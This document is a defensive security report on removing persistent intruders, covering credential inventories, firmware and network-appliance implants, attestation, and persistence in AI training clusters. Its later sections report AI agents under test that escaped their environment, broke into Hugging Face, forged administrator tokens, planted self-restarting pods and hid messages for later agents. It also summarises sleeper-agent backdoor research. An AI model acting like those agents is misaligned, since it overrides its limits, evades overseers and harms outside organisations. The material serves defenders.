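How the group obtained the key is still unknown. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, ranging from an insider to a quantum computer, and was still investigating them nine months later. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. Storm-0558 had broken into an engineer's account in 2021, which could have given it access to such a file. But Microsoft had never found a crash dump containing the key. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct its public statement until March 2024. It had no direct evidence connecting the 2021 break-in to the key, and it lacked the logs to determine how or when the group stole it.

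The Cyber Safety Review Board considered an unexplained theft far more serious than an explained one, because the victim cannot know whether it has closed the route the thief used. The Board left open whether Storm-0558 had taken other keys. It was also troubled that Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state group, got into Microsoft's e-mail and source code within months.

Other cloud providers had protections that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, records as many of its login tokens as possible in a database when it issues them, so a forged token has no entry. The comparison that finds golden tickets and forged assertions then becomes an automatic check at every login. An AI developer that issues its own tokens for access to its clusters can do the same, store the signing key in hardware that does not release it, and change the key on a fixed schedule. It has no such control over its cloud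 provider's tokens and keys, but it can collect the most detailed logs the provider offers, keep them for a long time and have someone write alerts for them.

### Credentials at an AI developer

Most of these cases involve e-mail and office networks, whereas access to model weights depends more on programs. Researchers usually reach a training cluster through a login server, and anyone who takes over that server can take any SSH key or cloud token left there for convenience. The job scheduler, which queues work and assigns it to machines, needs broad rights because it starts programs for every user. Its jobs read training data and write checkpoints, sometimes for weeks, so their credentials must either last that long or be renewed automatically. Short-lived credentials are safer, but if a job can renew its own credential, an intruder who controls the job can renew it too.

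Automated pipelines, which test and publish code whenever an engineer changes it, hold keys to many other systems. AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks with software tools, may also hold keys to code and cloud accounts. An alert like the State Department's works because most applications open mailboxes in a regular pattern, but an agent's work varies from task to task, so an intruder using its credentials is harder to detect. Giving each agent its own account, instead of a researcher's, at least separates the agent's actions from the researcher's in the logs and lets the team shut off the agent without locking out the researcher.

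Criminals already look for this kind of infrastructure. TeamPCP, a group associated with ransomware and cryptocurrency mining, is known for attacking Kubernetes clusters and poorly configured dashboards for Ray, software popular in AI work for spreading computing jobs across many machines. In March 2026, malware bearing the group's name appeared in Trivy, a free security scanner that many companies run in their pipelines. *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), by Trivy's developer Aqua Security, found the attribution to TeamPCP plausible but warned that the label could be false. Nobody has tied the attack to a state. The incident is a clear recent example of what can happen when a company replaces its credentials but misses some.

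### Why one missing credential is enough

The attack on Trivy began in late February, when an automated program exploited a misconfigured workflow and stole a privileged access token. According to StepSecurity, the attacker used the token to take over Trivy's public code repository and delete years of releases. Aqua disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but not all of them. On 19 March the intruder returned, published a malicious version of Trivy, and redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a related pipeline tool to code that stole credentials. Aqua's team contained this in about three hours. On 22 March, after the team had brought in outside investigators, someone published more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal code public.

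Aqua Security attributed the return on 19 March to credentials that were still valid after an incomplete replacement. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* adds that Aqua took a few days to revoke everything, during which the intruder could have used a working token to read the new secrets as they arrived. Neither account proves which credential the intruder used. If the intruder did read the new secrets, one remaining credential was enough to undo the replacement of all the others.

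A mass replacement therefore depends on a complete inventory of credentials. Human accounts are easier to inventory because a company can compare them with its payroll. Non-human accounts, which belong to programs, have no such list, but a team can build one by exporting the accounts, keys and tokens from every system that issues them: the staff directory, each cloud account, the code host, the cluster and any store of secrets. The team has to collect the lists of accepted SSH keys from the servers. For each credential, the inventory needs to include its owner, the systems it opens, where copies are held, when it was last used and how to revoke it.

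These exports will miss some credentials, so the team compares them with login records and searches code, pipeline settings and disks for stored secrets, including those for outside services. An account or key that appears in the login records but not in the inventory was either overlooked or belongs to an intruder. Entries without an owner need attention first. Such an entry may be a forgotten test account, but deleting it without checking whether anything depends on it can stop a training run, and keeping it may give the intruder a way in.

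The inventory also has to record which credentials lead to others. CISA told victims of the SolarWinds campaign to trace every credential that might be compromised to the systems it had accessed. It treats credentials on a compromised machine as at risk, and any system those accounts then accessed as compromised. The team repeats these two steps until it finds nothing new. It can safely limit the list to systems that the logs show a credential opened only if the logs are complete. Otherwise, the list needs to include every system the credential could have opened. CISA told agencies that could not show all the activity was harmless to assume the intruder had the highest level of access on the affected server.

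### Tracing one stolen pipeline token

Suppose an intruder steals a token that can change the pipeline for an AI developer's training tools. They can then run their own code on the build machine and read every secret the pipeline uses. The Trivy malware did this partly by searching the build machine's memory, so keeping secrets off the disk would not have been enough to protect them. It then ran the real scan, so users saw the output they expected.

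| | Credential | Where the intruder finds it | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pipeline token | Stolen at the start | The build machine |
| 2 | Cloud access key | Build machine | Storage for finished software |
| 3 | Registry password | Build machine | The store of packaged programs |
| 4 | SSH key | Build machine | The cluster's login server |
| 5 | Job scheduler's service token | Build machine | The secrets of jobs on the cluster |
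| 6 | A researcher's SSH key | Login server, through 4 | A server for testing models |
| 7 | Storage key | Job secrets, through 5 | Model checkpoints |
| 8 | AI agent's code token | Job secrets, through 5 | A second repository and its pipeline |
| 9 | Software signing key | Second pipeline, through 8 | Programs that the cluster will run |

The test server and the two software stores hold no further credentials, and the cluster's machines hold only job secrets that are already listed. The trace therefore ends at nine credentials, eight of which would remain valid if defenders revoked only the stolen token.

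Now suppose the inventory omits the agent's token because a researcher created it for a short experiment. The team replaces the other eight. The intruder uses the agent's token to change the second pipeline and reads the new signing key. They sign a program with it, the cluster runs the program, and the program reads the new storage key. They can copy checkpoints again without using any credentials the team replaced.

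To prevent this, the team should disable all nine credentials before it puts any replacement where an old one could read it. It should also search the logs for everything these credentials created since the theft, and add any account or key the intruder made to the table. It should rebuild any software the intruder could have altered. Afterwards, it should set an alert for attempts to use the nine disabled credentials, since only the intruder has a reason to try them once the company's own programs have switched to the new ones.

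## Implants in network devices, virtualisation hosts and firmware

Replacing every credential in a network helps only if the machines that create and store the new ones are free of implants. State-linked groups often put implants in places a company's security software cannot inspect, such as a firewall or the code that starts a server.

### Why intruders avoid ordinary computers

Most companies protect their laptops and servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that monitors the programs on a machine and reports suspicious behaviour to the security team. EDR runs on the operating system, so it cannot monitor code running on a separate chip, and code that runs before the operating system starts can change the information EDR receives. Owners cannot install EDR on many firewalls and other appliances (devices that come with fixed software for one job).

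*Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes how suspected Chinese intruders installed the Brickstorm backdoor on appliances that do not support EDR. Companies often leave such devices out of their inventories and central logs. The backdoor went undiscovered for 393 days on average, which may understate how long the group usually stays because the figure covers only intrusions that were eventually found. In many cases the intruders had been inside for longer than the victim kept logs, so Mandiant's investigators could no longer find out how they had entered. The victims included technology firms and providers of online software, which makes the campaign more relevant to AI developers than attacks on government offices.

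### The small computers inside a server

A server contains several smaller computers with their own firmware. The lowest-level one is the management controller, a chip that lets administrators remotely restart the server, view its screen and reinstall its operating system. It has its own processor and usually its own network connection, and it runs whenever the server is plugged in. Anyone who controls it can start the server from a disk image of their choice and, on many models, rewrite the boot firmware.

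Boot firmware is the first code that the main processor runs. It prepares the hardware and starts a bootloader, which loads the operating system. An implant at this stage runs before any security software and can alter each later stage as it loads.

Some network cards also have their own processors and operating systems, which handle tasks such as encryption before data reaches the main processor. An implant on such a card can copy or redirect traffic without leaving a trace in the server's operating system. In AI clusters, network cards often write data straight into the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run the model, so weights may pass through a card that the server's security software cannot inspect.

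### Virtualisation hosts: Brickstorm

A virtualisation host is a physical computer that runs several virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The hypervisor is the software that divides the hardware between them. VMware's hypervisor is ESXi, and administrators manage many hosts from a server called vCenter. EDR inside a virtual machine cannot monitor the hypervisor beneath it, but someone who controls the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's disk.

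In at least two cases, the Brickstorm intruders used vCenter to clone virtual machines that held credentials, such as domain controllers. They never switched the clones on, so the security software installed on them never ran. An intruder can read the password database straight from a clone's disk. The intruders usually deleted the clones soon afterwards, but vCenter's log recorded both the cloning and the deletion. The same method would work on a virtual machine with model weights on its disk, although a copy of that size should be easier to notice.

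CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, traces one intrusion by Chinese state-sponsored hackers. On 11 April 2024 they used a web shell to get into a web server. The next day they reached a domain controller on the internal network, and they then used a contractor's credentials to get into vCenter, where they installed Brickstorm. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, almost 17 months later. They also exported the cryptographic keys of the company's identity provider, which could let them forge sign-in assertions.

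Brickstorm is hard to remove because it checks whether it is running properly and reinstalls itself if it is not. The intruders typically worked through one infected appliance and kept at least two more in reserve. In one case they installed a copy on vCenter after the victim had begun its investigation, and set it to stay silent until a date months later. A team that looked only for suspicious connections would have missed this copy. In several other cases the intruders had already deleted Brickstorm from the live systems, and investigators found it only in old backups.

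Mandiant never saw the group use the same sample or the same command address against two victims, so a list of known bad files and addresses is of little use. Network records are more useful because an appliance's management address should contact almost nothing except the manufacturer, for updates and crash reports. Yoder and colleagues therefore advise treating any other outside connection as very suspicious. Google's later guide, *vSphere and BRICKSTORM Malware* (Carrera, 2026), concentrates on hardening vCenter and the ESXi hosts, because an intruder there works beneath the virtual machines that most security tools protect.

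A training cluster may run directly on physical machines, with no hypervisor for an intruder to take over. But the developer's login servers, secret stores and build machines, which hold credentials that give access to the cluster, may well be virtual. If the developer rents virtual machines from a cloud provider, only the provider can inspect the hypervisor.

### Cisco firewalls: implants that survived the patch

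In September 2025 CISA's emergency directive *ED 25-03* ordered US civilian agencies to examine their Cisco firewalls. It warned that intruders were using zero-days in Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliance (ASA) and altering the device's read-only memory, so that their access survived restarts and upgrades. Agencies had until the end of the next day to submit a core dump, a copy of a device's memory, from every public-facing ASA hardware appliance. If the dump showed a compromise, they had to disconnect the device from the network but leave it switched on. If it showed no compromise, they still had to permanently disconnect any model that Cisco would stop supporting by 30 September.

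The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) named the boot implant RayInitiator. NCSC's *RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025) explains that the implant altered the bootloader in the read-only memory of ASA models released in 2012. These models lacked secure boot, which stops a device from running startup code that the manufacturer hasn't validly signed. RayInitiator let the intruders load a second implant, Line Viper, into the firewall's memory. Line Viper could record the commands that administrators typed and let the intruders' devices skip the login checks. CISA noted that secure boot on Firepower, another Cisco firewall line, would detect the altered bootloader.

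The intruders found another way to stay on Firepower devices. On 23 April 2026 CISA (2026) announced that it and the NCSC had analysed Firestarter, an implant for Firepower and the related Secure Firewall devices. Fixed Intel's *FIRESTARTER Backdoor* (2026), a copy of the two agencies' report, gives the history of one infected device at a US agency. CISA believes intruders broke into the device in early September 2025, and they had installed Firestarter by 25 September. The US agency then patched the device as CISA had ordered, but the implant remained. In March 2026 the intruders used it to put Line Viper back without exploiting the flaws again. Line Viper had given them access to the device's administrator passwords, certificates and private keys.

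CISA found the intrusion when its network monitoring detected suspicious connections from the device. The firewall's own logs would probably not have revealed Firestarter, which creates no events that standard monitoring tools detect. The agencies' report is strong evidence that the implant can survive a patch, but it is weak evidence of how many firewalls are infected because it is based on one sample from one victim.

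Firestarter survives an orderly restart without altering the read-only memory that secure boot protects. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, found that it saves itself to disk when the restart begins and adds itself to a list of programs to run at startup. Once it is running again, it restores the original list and deletes its file, so the disk of a running device can look clean. An administrator who restarts the device normally to clear its memory therefore preserves the implant, whereas cutting the power removes it before it can save itself. Talos attributes the attacks to the group behind ArcaneDoor, a state-sponsored espionage campaign against network devices that Cisco disclosed in 2024.

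CISA and Cisco recommend different remedies. CISA said unplugging the device was the only way to remove Firestarter, and told owners to disconnect every power supply for a minute. Cisco agrees that unplugging works but warns that it can damage the disk, so it strongly recommends reimaging, which means wiping the device and installing a fixed release. A team that has already copied the device's memory can do both. Cisco also advises owners of a compromised device to distrust its entire configuration and generate new keys and certificates.

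FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for the US government, told providers to install Cisco's new fix by 24 April and unplug every affected public-facing firewall by 29 April, even if they had found no evidence of an intruder. An AI developer whose administrators log in through the same firewalls could reasonably do the same.

### Ivanti gateways: the limits of a built-in checker

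Ivanti Connect Secure is a gateway for staff who log in from outside. Ivanti's Integrity Checker Tool looks for files that differ from the expected ones. In February 2024, CISA (2024) and its partners in several countries warned that intruders could deceive the tool and might be able to keep full control of a gateway even after a factory reset.

According to the passage that TechTarget quotes, the tool missed real compromises in several incidents, but CISA had shown only in a laboratory that an intruder could survive a reset. SC Media's *CISA warns of root persistence in hacked Ivanti devices* reports that intruders had overwritten files, changed their dates and remounted part of the disk to make a compromised gateway look clean.

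Ivanti responded that it had seen no successful persistence of this kind and that the laboratory technique would not work on a live device, because a remote intruder would lose the connection to the gateway during the attempt. This may be right, but the lack of observed cases is weak evidence, because the checker that should have found them had already missed other compromises. Ivanti's updated tool improves on this by giving customers a readable snapshot of all the files on the gateway, which they can examine on another machine.

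A factory reset usually restores software from a copy stored on the device, so an intruder who can alter that copy, or the program that restores it, may survive the reset. Installing an image from outside the device avoids this problem. When Ivanti's gateways had another serious flaw in January 2025, CISA told owners to perform a factory reset before patching, even if they found no compromise, and to search connected systems. In March, CISA (2025) published an analysis of Resurge, malware associated with that flaw. The agency again recommended a factory reset for the highest confidence, but told owners of virtual and cloud versions to use a clean image from an external source.

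### Barracuda mail gateways: replacement despite a patch

Barracuda, which sells appliances that screen e-mail for malware, went further than any of these instructions when it told customers on 6 June 2023 to replace affected appliances "regardless of patch version level" (Krebs on Security, 2023). According to the same article, the company had discovered a zero-day in its Email Security Gateway on 19 May and released a patch the next day, but attackers had been using the flaw since October 2022. AUSCERT, an Australian emergency response team that relayed the order, noted that investigators had found malware for persistent access and signs of data theft.

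Barracuda did not explain why wiping the appliances was not enough, according to ITPro's *Barracuda Networks says hacked devices “must be immediately replaced” despite patches*. In an advisory quoted by ADMIN Magazine's *Barracuda Urges Replacement of ESG Devices*, the security firm Rapid7 inferred that the malware persisted at a level that wiping could not reach. Rapid7 based this on Barracuda's instruction to replace the appliances, not on examining one. Replacement could be sensible even if Rapid7 was wrong, because it is quicker than asking every customer to investigate a device they cannot easily look inside.

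### Copying a device's memory

A copy of a device's memory shows what the device was running at the time. It may be the only evidence of an implant that has deleted its own files. CISA calls memory analysis the primary way to detect Firestarter. Analysts search the copy for code from known implants and for code that is not in the manufacturer's release.

The device's own software usually makes the copy, so an implant that controls this software can interfere with it. CISA's *Supplemental Direction ED 25-03* warned that the intruders had tampered with the autocomplete function on ASA firewalls. If an administrator pressed the Tab key, the device crashed and evidence could be lost. CISA told staff to type each command in full and in the order given. It also told them not to block the intruders' addresses without consulting the agency, because the group was watching for changes and could quickly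 switch to new addresses.

Line Viper also falsified what administrators saw. It recorded network traffic without appearing in the list of active recordings, and it suppressed selected log messages. ASA firewalls normally log each connection that a user opens or closes, so a gap in these messages may reveal the tampering and show when it began. The firewalls also check their memory every minute, and CISA treats a halt in the count of these checks as possible evidence of compromise.

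CISA's advice on restarting has changed. In 2025 it told ASA owners to restart before making a core dump, because this gave the best chance of a usable copy. In 2026 it told agencies with possible Firestarter infections not to restart, patch or reconfigure the device until they had collected the evidence and consulted CISA. RayInitiator survives a restart, but implants that exist only in memory do not, so a team that does not know which implant it faces should copy the memory before restarting. For a virtual appliance, the team can copy the memory from the hypervisor without relying on the appliance's software, provided the hypervisor is clean.

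### Comparing firmware with the manufacturer's copy

To check firmware, analysts copy it from the device, calculate its hash (a short value that changes if any part of the file changes), and compare that with the hash of the manufacturer's release. If the two match, the copied firmware is the manufacturer's. This check works even against an implant that nobody has seen before. The NCSC did not publish hashes of the implants RayInitiator and Line Viper, because the intruders built a separate version for each victim, so the hash of one copy would not match another.

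If the device calculates its own hash, an implant can report the expected hash. CISA asked owners of Cisco ASA firewalls to hash the running code on the device, copy the code to another machine and hash it again there. This reveals damage in transfer and some inconsistencies, but an implant that controls both the hash and copy commands could return the expected hash and a clean copy. A safer method is to copy the contents of the storage chip while the device is off, either by removing the chip or by attaching a reader to it. This takes skilled work on each device and may damage it.

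A matching hash does not show that the whole device is clean. Devices often store settings and accounts separately from the firmware, and these differ between owners, so the manufacturer cannot publish a hash for them. Firestarter used a startup list to return after a restart, so comparing only the boot firmware would have missed it. The method also assumes that the manufacturer's release is trustworthy.

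### Measured boot and attestation

Secure boot blocks unapproved startup code, while measured boot keeps a record of what ran. Before each stage of startup hands over to the next, it calculates the next stage's hash and sends it to a security chip. The chip combines the hash with the value already in one of its registers:

new value = hash(old value followed by new measurement)

Software can only add measurements to the register, not set it to a chosen value, so later code cannot erase the record of a stage that has already run. If one stage differs from the approved version, the final value differs too.

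Attestation lets another machine check this record. The checker sends the security chip a random number, and the chip signs it together with the register values, using a key that never leaves the chip. The random number stops an intruder from reusing an old report. If the signature is valid and the values match the approved ones, the checker has good evidence about which firmware and software the machine being checked started with.

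The report is less informative about what happened after startup. Line Viper was loaded into the memory of a device that was already running, and most boot measurements would not record that kind of change. The report also covers only the parts that the startup process measured, so a management controller or network card may have an implant even when the main processor starts normally. The first stage of startup must also be trustworthy, because it measures everything that follows. If an intruder can replace it, the implant can send the chip the hashes of clean software while running something else.

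An intruder who controls one server may also forward the checker's request to a clean server and return that server's valid report, so the developer needs a record of which key belongs to which server. The developer also has to protect the checking machine and its list of approved values, because anyone who can edit that list can approve their own implant.

Even with these limits, attestation is the only one of these methods that a developer can repeat across a whole cluster every day. If an intruder has altered the firmware of 20 servers in a cluster of 10,000, analysts would have to read the chips of about 1,400 randomly chosen servers to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of the 20, assuming they never overlook an implant. They can use attestation to check every server and read chips only on those that fail or hold the most valuable data.

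### Rebuilding a GPU server

The Brickstorm, Cisco, Ivanti and Barracuda cases involve network devices or virtualisation hosts, so they are only indirect evidence about the GPU servers that train and run models. They show that state-linked groups will write implants for a particular product and can keep them working through an upgrade. A GPU server has more places for such an implant than a firewall does, and reinstalling its operating system does not clean most of them.

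| Part | What remains after reinstalling the operating system | How to check it | How to restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Its firmware, accounts and settings | Compare the firmware, list the accounts, and record its traffic from outside | Rewrite the chip directly, or replace the main board |
| Boot firmware | All of it | Attestation, or a copy read directly from the chip | Rewrite the chip directly, or replace the main board |
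| Network card with its own processor | Its firmware and operating system | Attestation if the card supports it, and traffic recorded at the switch | Reinstall both from a trusted machine, or replace the card |
| GPU | Its firmware | Attestation if the model supports it | Reinstall the firmware, or replace the GPU if it still fails |
| Disk | The disk's own firmware | Compare the firmware if the manufacturer supplies a way to read it | Replace the disk |

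The team should restore each server's management controller first, then the boot firmware and the cards, and install the operating system last. Administrators usually reinstall large numbers of servers through these controllers, and an implant in one can alter the new system as it arrives or change the boot settings afterwards. The team should also keep the controllers on a separate network, where one infected controller cannot reach the others and researchers' machines cannot reach any of them.

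An ordinary firmware update may not remove an implant from a controller. The firmware already on the chip usually receives the update and reports the new version number, so an implant can discard the update and report success. Writing to the chip directly avoids this problem. Some servers have a separate protected chip that checks and restores the firmware before the controller starts, which has much the same effect without opening the case.

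A developer that rents whole physical servers from a cloud provider is using hardware that previous tenants controlled, and only the provider can rewrite most of its firmware. The developer can ask for attestation reports and a written account of how the provider cleans each server between customers. If it suspects an implant, it should first ask the provider to take the server out of service and keep it unchanged, because returning the server protects the developer's data from then on but may destroy the evidence.

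### When to replace the hardware

Replacing a device is safest when nobody can rewrite the affected chip without relying on its existing firmware, or when nobody outside the manufacturer can check the result. Replacement is also right when the manufacturer no longer fixes flaws, since the device would still be vulnerable after cleaning. CISA applied this rule to old ASA firewalls whether or not it had found an intruder on them.

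Price is the main objection to replacing GPU servers. A mail gateway is cheap compared with the weights of a frontier model, but replacing thousands of GPU servers is expensive and could halt training for months. The developer can often limit the expense and disruption by replacing only the suspect part. Management controllers and boot firmware chips are normally on the main board, so replacing the board can remove both, and the GPUs can stay in use after passing their own checks. A server that only tests small models may not need a new board if the developer moves it to a network with no route to the weights.

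New hardware still needs the latest patches, new passwords and a review of any settings that staff copy from the old device. The old device should go to analysts instead of being scrapped, because it may contain the best evidence of what the intruder did.

### RAND's design for inference data centres

A developer could also design the site to limit what an implant can do. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) sets out a design meant to reach SL5 for facilities that run trained models. The design divides the facility into strictly separate parts and connects some of them with data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. Depending on its direction, a diode would stop an implant behind it from either receiving commands or sending weights out through that connection.

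Users still have to send requests and receive answers, so data must travel both ways somewhere. RAND proposes applying formal methods to the rules that govern exchanges between the separate parts. These methods prove mathematically that a component behaves as its specification requires. RAND also proposes simple, purpose-built components, which leave less code in which to hide an implant and less for analysts to check. The proofs cover only the specification, however, so they cannot rule out that someone altered a chip before delivery.

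In 2024 RAND accepted that some SL5 requirements were not yet feasible. It now argues that developers can build these centres with proven technology, but the centres it proposes are much more limited in scope. They would have limited connections, fixed software and tightly restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Fixed software would make attestation easier because the approved values would rarely change, but it would be a poor fit for a training cluster, where researchers change the code every day.

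## Training clusters, build systems and AI agents

A training cluster runs code that researchers change every day, much of it from outside the company. An intruder can use this to keep access even after a server has been cleaned. When a team rewrites the firmware and reinstalls the operating system, the server still fetches programs, packages, data and model files from elsewhere on the network, and any of these may let the intruder back in.

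Much of the public evidence on these hiding places comes from a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. The agents also took over parts of OpenAI's own research network. Because the intruders were AI agents and not a state-linked group, the case is good evidence about where access can persist in AI systems but poor evidence about how a patient human intruder would use it.

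### Container images and start-up jobs

Engineers package most cluster programs as container images, which bundle each program with the files it needs. Kubernetes runs these in small groups called pods. Kubernetes follows instructions stored in the control plane, such as an order to keep one copy of a program running on every machine. An intruder who adds such an instruction does not need to hide a file on any server. If a defender stops the intruder's program, Kubernetes restarts it, and also starts it on servers the team has just rebuilt.

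At Hugging Face, the agents created a pod with access to its host machine's disk and then set up self-restarting programs across eleven machines, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a detailed summary of the company's account. A team that finds such programs has to delete whatever restarts them before cleaning the machines.

To find unwanted jobs, the team exports the full list of jobs from the control plane and compares it with the configuration engineers approved. The cluster can also use admission controls, which are rules it checks before starting a pod, to refuse any image without a valid signature. Hugging Face tightened its admission controls after the intrusion. However, someone with full rights over the control plane can rewrite these rules, so the approved configuration belongs on a separate system. A signature also doesn't cover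 code that a program downloads after it starts.

An image's name is weak evidence of its contents. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 describes how agents placed their own image in an internal cache under the name of a trusted one. The next machine to request the trusted image could have received and run the agents' image instead, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine did. A cluster that requests images by hash instead of by name would reject such a substitute if engineers had recorded the trusted image's hash before the swap.

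### Build pipelines and package worms

A build service can sign a record of which source code and steps produced a package. The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) standard grades these records. At its Build Level 3, the service keeps the signing key out of reach of the code it builds, so an intruder who alters that code can't simply forge a record.

Package worms, malicious programs that spread themselves through software packages, show the limits of this check. In September 2025, a worm named Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. It stole publishing credentials from developers who had installed an infected package, then used them to publish infected versions of the developers' own packages. Removing one bad package did not stop the worm, because it could use the stolen credentials to publish another.

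Tech Jacks Solutions' *CSA Post-Mortem Confirms 172-Package AI Supply Chain Campaign* summarises a report by the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry body, on a related campaign in 2026. Two waves of attacks compromised 172 AI-related packages and 5,561 code repositories, including the official software kit of the French AI developer Mistral. The CSA called it the first publicly documented attack to produce valid SLSA Build Level 3 records. Such a record shows where and how a package was built, not whether the code is safe. If an intruder gets malicious code into the approved build, the service will sign the result, and the record will be accurate but give no protection.

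The team can also rebuild the package from the same source, on a machine the intruder could not have reached, and compare the hashes of the two builds. Different hashes may indicate tampering during the build, but they can also have harmless causes, since many builds record details such as the time of day. If the malicious code is in the source or in a package the source depends on, both builds will contain it and the hashes will match. Developers can reduce this risk by accepting only the exact versions of outside packages that they have reviewed.

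A pipeline can also run an intruder's code without publishing anything. OpenAI reports that its agents changed a private Hugging Face repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. This started the pipeline, which ran a program that contacted an outside address. The request was never merged, and its branch was later deleted. Anyone who reviewed only the finished code would have found no trace of the change, so a team also has to read the pipeline's run history.

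### The package mirror at OpenAI

Many companies keep a package mirror, an internal server that stores copies of public software packages so that other machines don't have to download them from the internet. The mirror is an attractive target for intruders who want to keep their access, because every machine in the cluster gets software from it. One of the few detailed accounts of a clean-up inside a frontier AI developer concerns OpenAI's package mirror.

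The agents first gained administrator rights on the mirror on 26 June. One created a lasting user account, and others installed plugins that let them run commands on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that it could continue. On 4 July the overloaded mirror stopped working, and on 5 July responders found the account, the plugins and several unauthorised repositories. They took the mirror offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. The tests resumed on 7 July.

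By 13 July the agents had used another flaw to run code on the mirror and copy the key that signed its administrator tokens. On 19 July, agents running a different model found leftover key material and code for forging tokens in a part of the mirror's cache that anyone could read. They used these to forge a new administrator token and, as OpenAI notes, did not need an implant. They then gained full control of a Kubernetes cluster connected to the mirror.

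OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert that day. In the first hours of 20 July, responders stopped six pods, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had been using to exchange messages. They also reimaged the machines they knew were compromised and began fully rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. OpenAI later removed the mirror from this research environment.

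A hash manifest, which lists files with their expected hashes, would help a team find altered packages on a mirror. As with firmware, it would not reveal an added account. Checking only the listed files would also miss a stolen key saved beside them. The team therefore also has to inspect the mirror's accounts, plugins and unlisted files, and replace the signing key.

### Datasets and saved model files

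Some saved model files can run code when a program opens them. The best-known format is pickle, a Python format for storing objects. If an intruder replaces a checkpoint with a malicious pickle file, their code will run the next time a training job resumes from it. Rebuilding the cluster does not help if the team then restores the same checkpoint. A dataset that comes with its own loading script can also run an intruder's code.

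Scanners search these files for dangerous instructions, but they miss code that is downloaded later. In May 2026, a repository posing as OpenAI's reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. According to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026), the repository's loading script downloaded the harmful program only when someone ran the script, so a scan of the stored files could not detect the program. Because the program also deleted itself, CipherWatch told victims to look for new start-up items, scheduled jobs and SSH keys. The security firm HiddenLayer found six more repositories with nearly the same script under another account, according to a report reposted by longform.social.

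File formats that cannot contain programs are safer. trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume* recommends safetensors for weights and Parquet for datasets in place of pickle and loading scripts. A developer with old pickle checkpoints can convert them on an isolated machine. These formats don't protect against flaws in the software that reads a file or its settings. One of the two methods the agents used against Hugging Face made a server disclose its files, including credentials, without running any code from the dataset.

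### Stored instructions, memory and tools of AI agents

An AI coding agent usually reads a file of standing instructions at the start of each session, and it may also keep a memory of earlier sessions. Its settings list the tools it can use, and some of these are programs that start when the agent does. An intruder who can edit these files can persist without an implant. They might add an instruction to include a certain package in every new project, or a tool that sends the agent's credentials to an outside server. The agent acts with the permissions of the researcher who runs it.

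Defenders can keep an agent's instructions and tool settings in a code repository, require a second person to approve changes, and compare each machine's copy with the approved one. The security company Elastic offers rules that raise an alert when an unusual program changes an AI tool's configuration or when someone starts the tool with its permission checks turned off. These rules may miss changes the agent itself makes, because it normally edits those files. Reviewers may also overlook a harmful instruction because it can be an ordinary English sentence. The agent's memory is even harder to check this way because it is meant to change. After a suspected intrusion, the simplest remedy is to erase the memory and restore the settings from a version from before the intrusion.

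Agents can also pass information to later agents through places that nobody intended as memory. In May 2026, agents in training at OpenAI began leaving notes for one another on the package mirror. After the clean-up in early July, agents started putting messages in folder names instead. One agent posted 14 Hugging Face credentials, making them available to agents in later tests. Erasing each agent's memory would have left these messages in place, so a team has to check any storage that several agents can write to.

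### Altered weights

An intruder may want to change a model instead of copying it. A developer can sign the hash of a finished model to detect later changes to its weights, but this won't detect changes the intruder caused earlier by altering the training data or code.

The agents at OpenAI behaved in a way that a hash could not have revealed. The ones that invented the folder-name messages ran a model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier notes were in use. OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning that a model had written out during one of the training runs involved, and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common as training went on. OpenAI believes the habit came from legitimate training in which agents gained by working together. Nobody had planted it, and every file in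 the training run could have had a valid signature.

Deliberately planted behaviour may be even harder to find, because a model can act normally until it receives a particular trigger. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. In follow-up work, the researchers could detect it from the models' internal activity, but they warned that the method might not work on behaviour that arose in another way. Such tests can therefore reveal a problem, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model has not been altered.

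The history of the training run is often a better guide. A developer that keeps signed records of its data, code and checkpoints can compare each with a copy stored out of the intruder's reach. It can also repeat part of the training from an early checkpoint and compare the results. Large training runs rarely repeat exactly, because small rounding differences build up, so this comparison catches large changes more easily than subtle ones. If doubt remains, the developer can retrain from a checkpoint saved before the intrusion, though this is very expensive.

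OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model behind most of the attack and of models derived from it. It moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, deleted the copies elsewhere and began replacing the encryption keys. Staff had reported the whole model family shut down by 23 July, but on 29 July they found another checkpoint still in use. An inventory of checkpoints, like one of credentials, can be incomplete.

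### How Hugging Face detected the intrusion

Hugging Face noticed the attack through software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits this software with connecting several separate signals. The agents had entered its production systems on Saturday 11 July, through the servers that process users' datasets, and the company cut off their network access on Monday 13 July.

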